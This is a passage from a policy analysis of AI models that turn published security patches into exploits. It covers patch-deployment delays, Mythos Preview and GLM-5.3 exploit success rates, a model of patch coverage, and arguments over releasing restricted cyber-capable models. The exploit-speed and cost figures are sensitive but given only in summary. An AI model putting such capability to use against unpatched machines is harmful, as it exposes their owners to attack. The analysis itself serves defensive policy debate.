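Users must then install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. In another study, covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the patch after 27 days when the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days when users had to act. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

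The Mythos announcement made company boards pay attention to the problem. Alspach interviewed security consultants for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026), and they described real but very uneven progress. Many companies still needed weeks or months to patch. One consultant said that most clients had at first wanted only to patch faster, but later realized they had to rethink which weaknesses mattered most.

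These delays have become more dangerous because AI models can quickly turn a published fix into an exploit, which usually took attackers weeks in the past. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit for a repaired Firefox flaw in less than an hour. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release the fixes they studied after publishing them in its source code.

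They repeated the experiment on 21 Windows vulnerabilities, for which the model had no source code. It produced eight complete exploits, at an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those 14. Under Microsoft's automated update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled computers, and a computer may not restart to apply it until day 11. The model would have finished all eight exploits before any of these computers received the patch.

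If the developer releases the model while maintainers are publishing thousands of fixes, an attacker can give it the latest fixes and attack machines that have not installed them, without searching for new vulnerabilities.

So far, records of real attacks do not clearly show this happening. Lbath and colleagues studied the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022, with no trend. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, however, reported that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both findings can be correct because VulnCheck included flaws that attackers took much longer to exploit, which the 90-day limit excludes.

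The median delay may have fallen to 80 days without attackers becoming faster. When the number of new vulnerabilities grows quickly, a list of exploited ones will contain more recent entries, which lowers the median. VulnCheck also found that the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, so there is little sign of a wave of new zero-day attacks.

### What four months of waiting bought

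Restricting a model protects software only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. In August, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Lbath and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. With 410 attempts, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

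That comparison used a benchmark of browser flaws and measured exploit writing rather than the discovery of flaws in new code. Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Lbath and colleagues estimate a delay of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months.

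A rough calculation shows how much protection such a delay can buy. Suppose maintainers receive a report on the first day, and that the waits for a fix and for its installation both follow exponential distributions. Take medians of 107 and 34 days, near the middle of the ranges above. If a = ln 2/107 and b = ln 2/34, the share of affected machines protected after t days is

P(t) = 1 − (b·e^(−at) − a·e^(−bt))/(b − a).

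This assumes that maintainers eventually fix every flaw. If they only ever fix a quarter, which is roughly the share fixed so far from bulk reports, P(t) is a quarter as large.

| Time since the report | Machines protected if every flaw is eventually fixed | Machines protected if a quarter are |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37% | 9% |
| 8 months | 70% | 17% |
| 12 months | 86% | 22% |

A four-month delay therefore helps, but it is far too short to finish the patching. For projects that can fix everything, another four months would nearly double the protection. For the others, waiting longer achieves little, and Anthropic would do more good by paying people to check reports and write patches. Even these figures are optimistic. They assume that Anthropic reports each vulnerability on the first day, but most of its candidate vulnerabilities had not reached a maintainer after seven months.

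### The case for release on imperfect evidence

By the autumn, a supporter of general release could argue that withholding Mythos Preview no longer achieved much. Attackers could use GLM-5.3, so the restriction mainly affected people who followed the rules. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of their abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have those abilities. They also found no measured effect of identity checks and similar access controls on misuse.

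The fix rates strengthen this argument. If vulnerabilities get fixed most reliably when the code's owner finds them, the best defence may be to give every owner a strong model. Glasswing's 200 partners are a tiny fraction of the organisations that maintain software. A small company outside the programme has to wait for someone else's report or use a weaker model than its attackers may soon have.

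Supporters can also point to the attack records, where the delay before listed attacks hardly changed during 2026, even though public models became much better at finding vulnerabilities and disclosures more than doubled. Waiting for proof that software is nearly free of vulnerabilities would mean waiting indefinitely, since both the catalogue and Anthropic's totals were still growing in October.

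A model that runs on its developer's computers can also be withdrawn, unlike one that people have downloaded. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and later restored it for some American organisations with the government's approval. A developer could release a model, watch for misuse and restrict access again if attacks increased. Restricting access would not undo earlier attacks, but it makes a mistaken release less harmful than publishing the weights would be.

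### The case against

The attack records are weaker evidence than they seem. Lbath and colleagues' latest figures on the time to attack cover vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3 came out in August. During the period they measured, the strongest models were either restricted or had safeguards, so the records cannot show what happens when anyone can use such a model freely. Lbath and colleagues say they cannot tell from the data whether defence has succeeded or attackers have not yet adopted the tools at scale.

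GLM-5.3 also undermines only the case for withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since produced stronger models, and the same argument would not justify releasing Mythos 5.2 without safeguards unless an open model had caught up with it too. Each new model gives defenders another few months with a model that attackers lack. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, which found 948 exploitable vulnerabilities after months of work with earlier models, suggests how valuable those months could be.

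Maintainers can benefit from a strong model without the public having access to it. Open-source projects can request a scan from Anthropic's OSS Scanner and receive the findings, as curl did in November. Vetted security teams can apply for fuller access through the company's verification programme. These arrangements are slower and exclude some legitimate users, but they partly address the complaint that restrictions hurt only defenders. They would address it more fully if Anthropic also helped write and check the fixes.

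The strongest reason not to release the model is the backlog of thousands of vulnerabilities that have been reported but not fixed. The Firefox tests suggest that attackers with the same model tend to find the same flaws as defenders. If so, attackers would find these unfixed vulnerabilities first.

On the evidence from November, withholding Mythos Preview had become hard to justify as a way to prevent exploit writing, because a comparable model was free to download. Releasing Anthropic's strongest model without cyber safeguards would have been much harder to justify than releasing Mythos Preview, because the company had sent maintainers fewer than one in seven of its candidate findings, and maintainers had fixed at most one in eight of the ones it sent.
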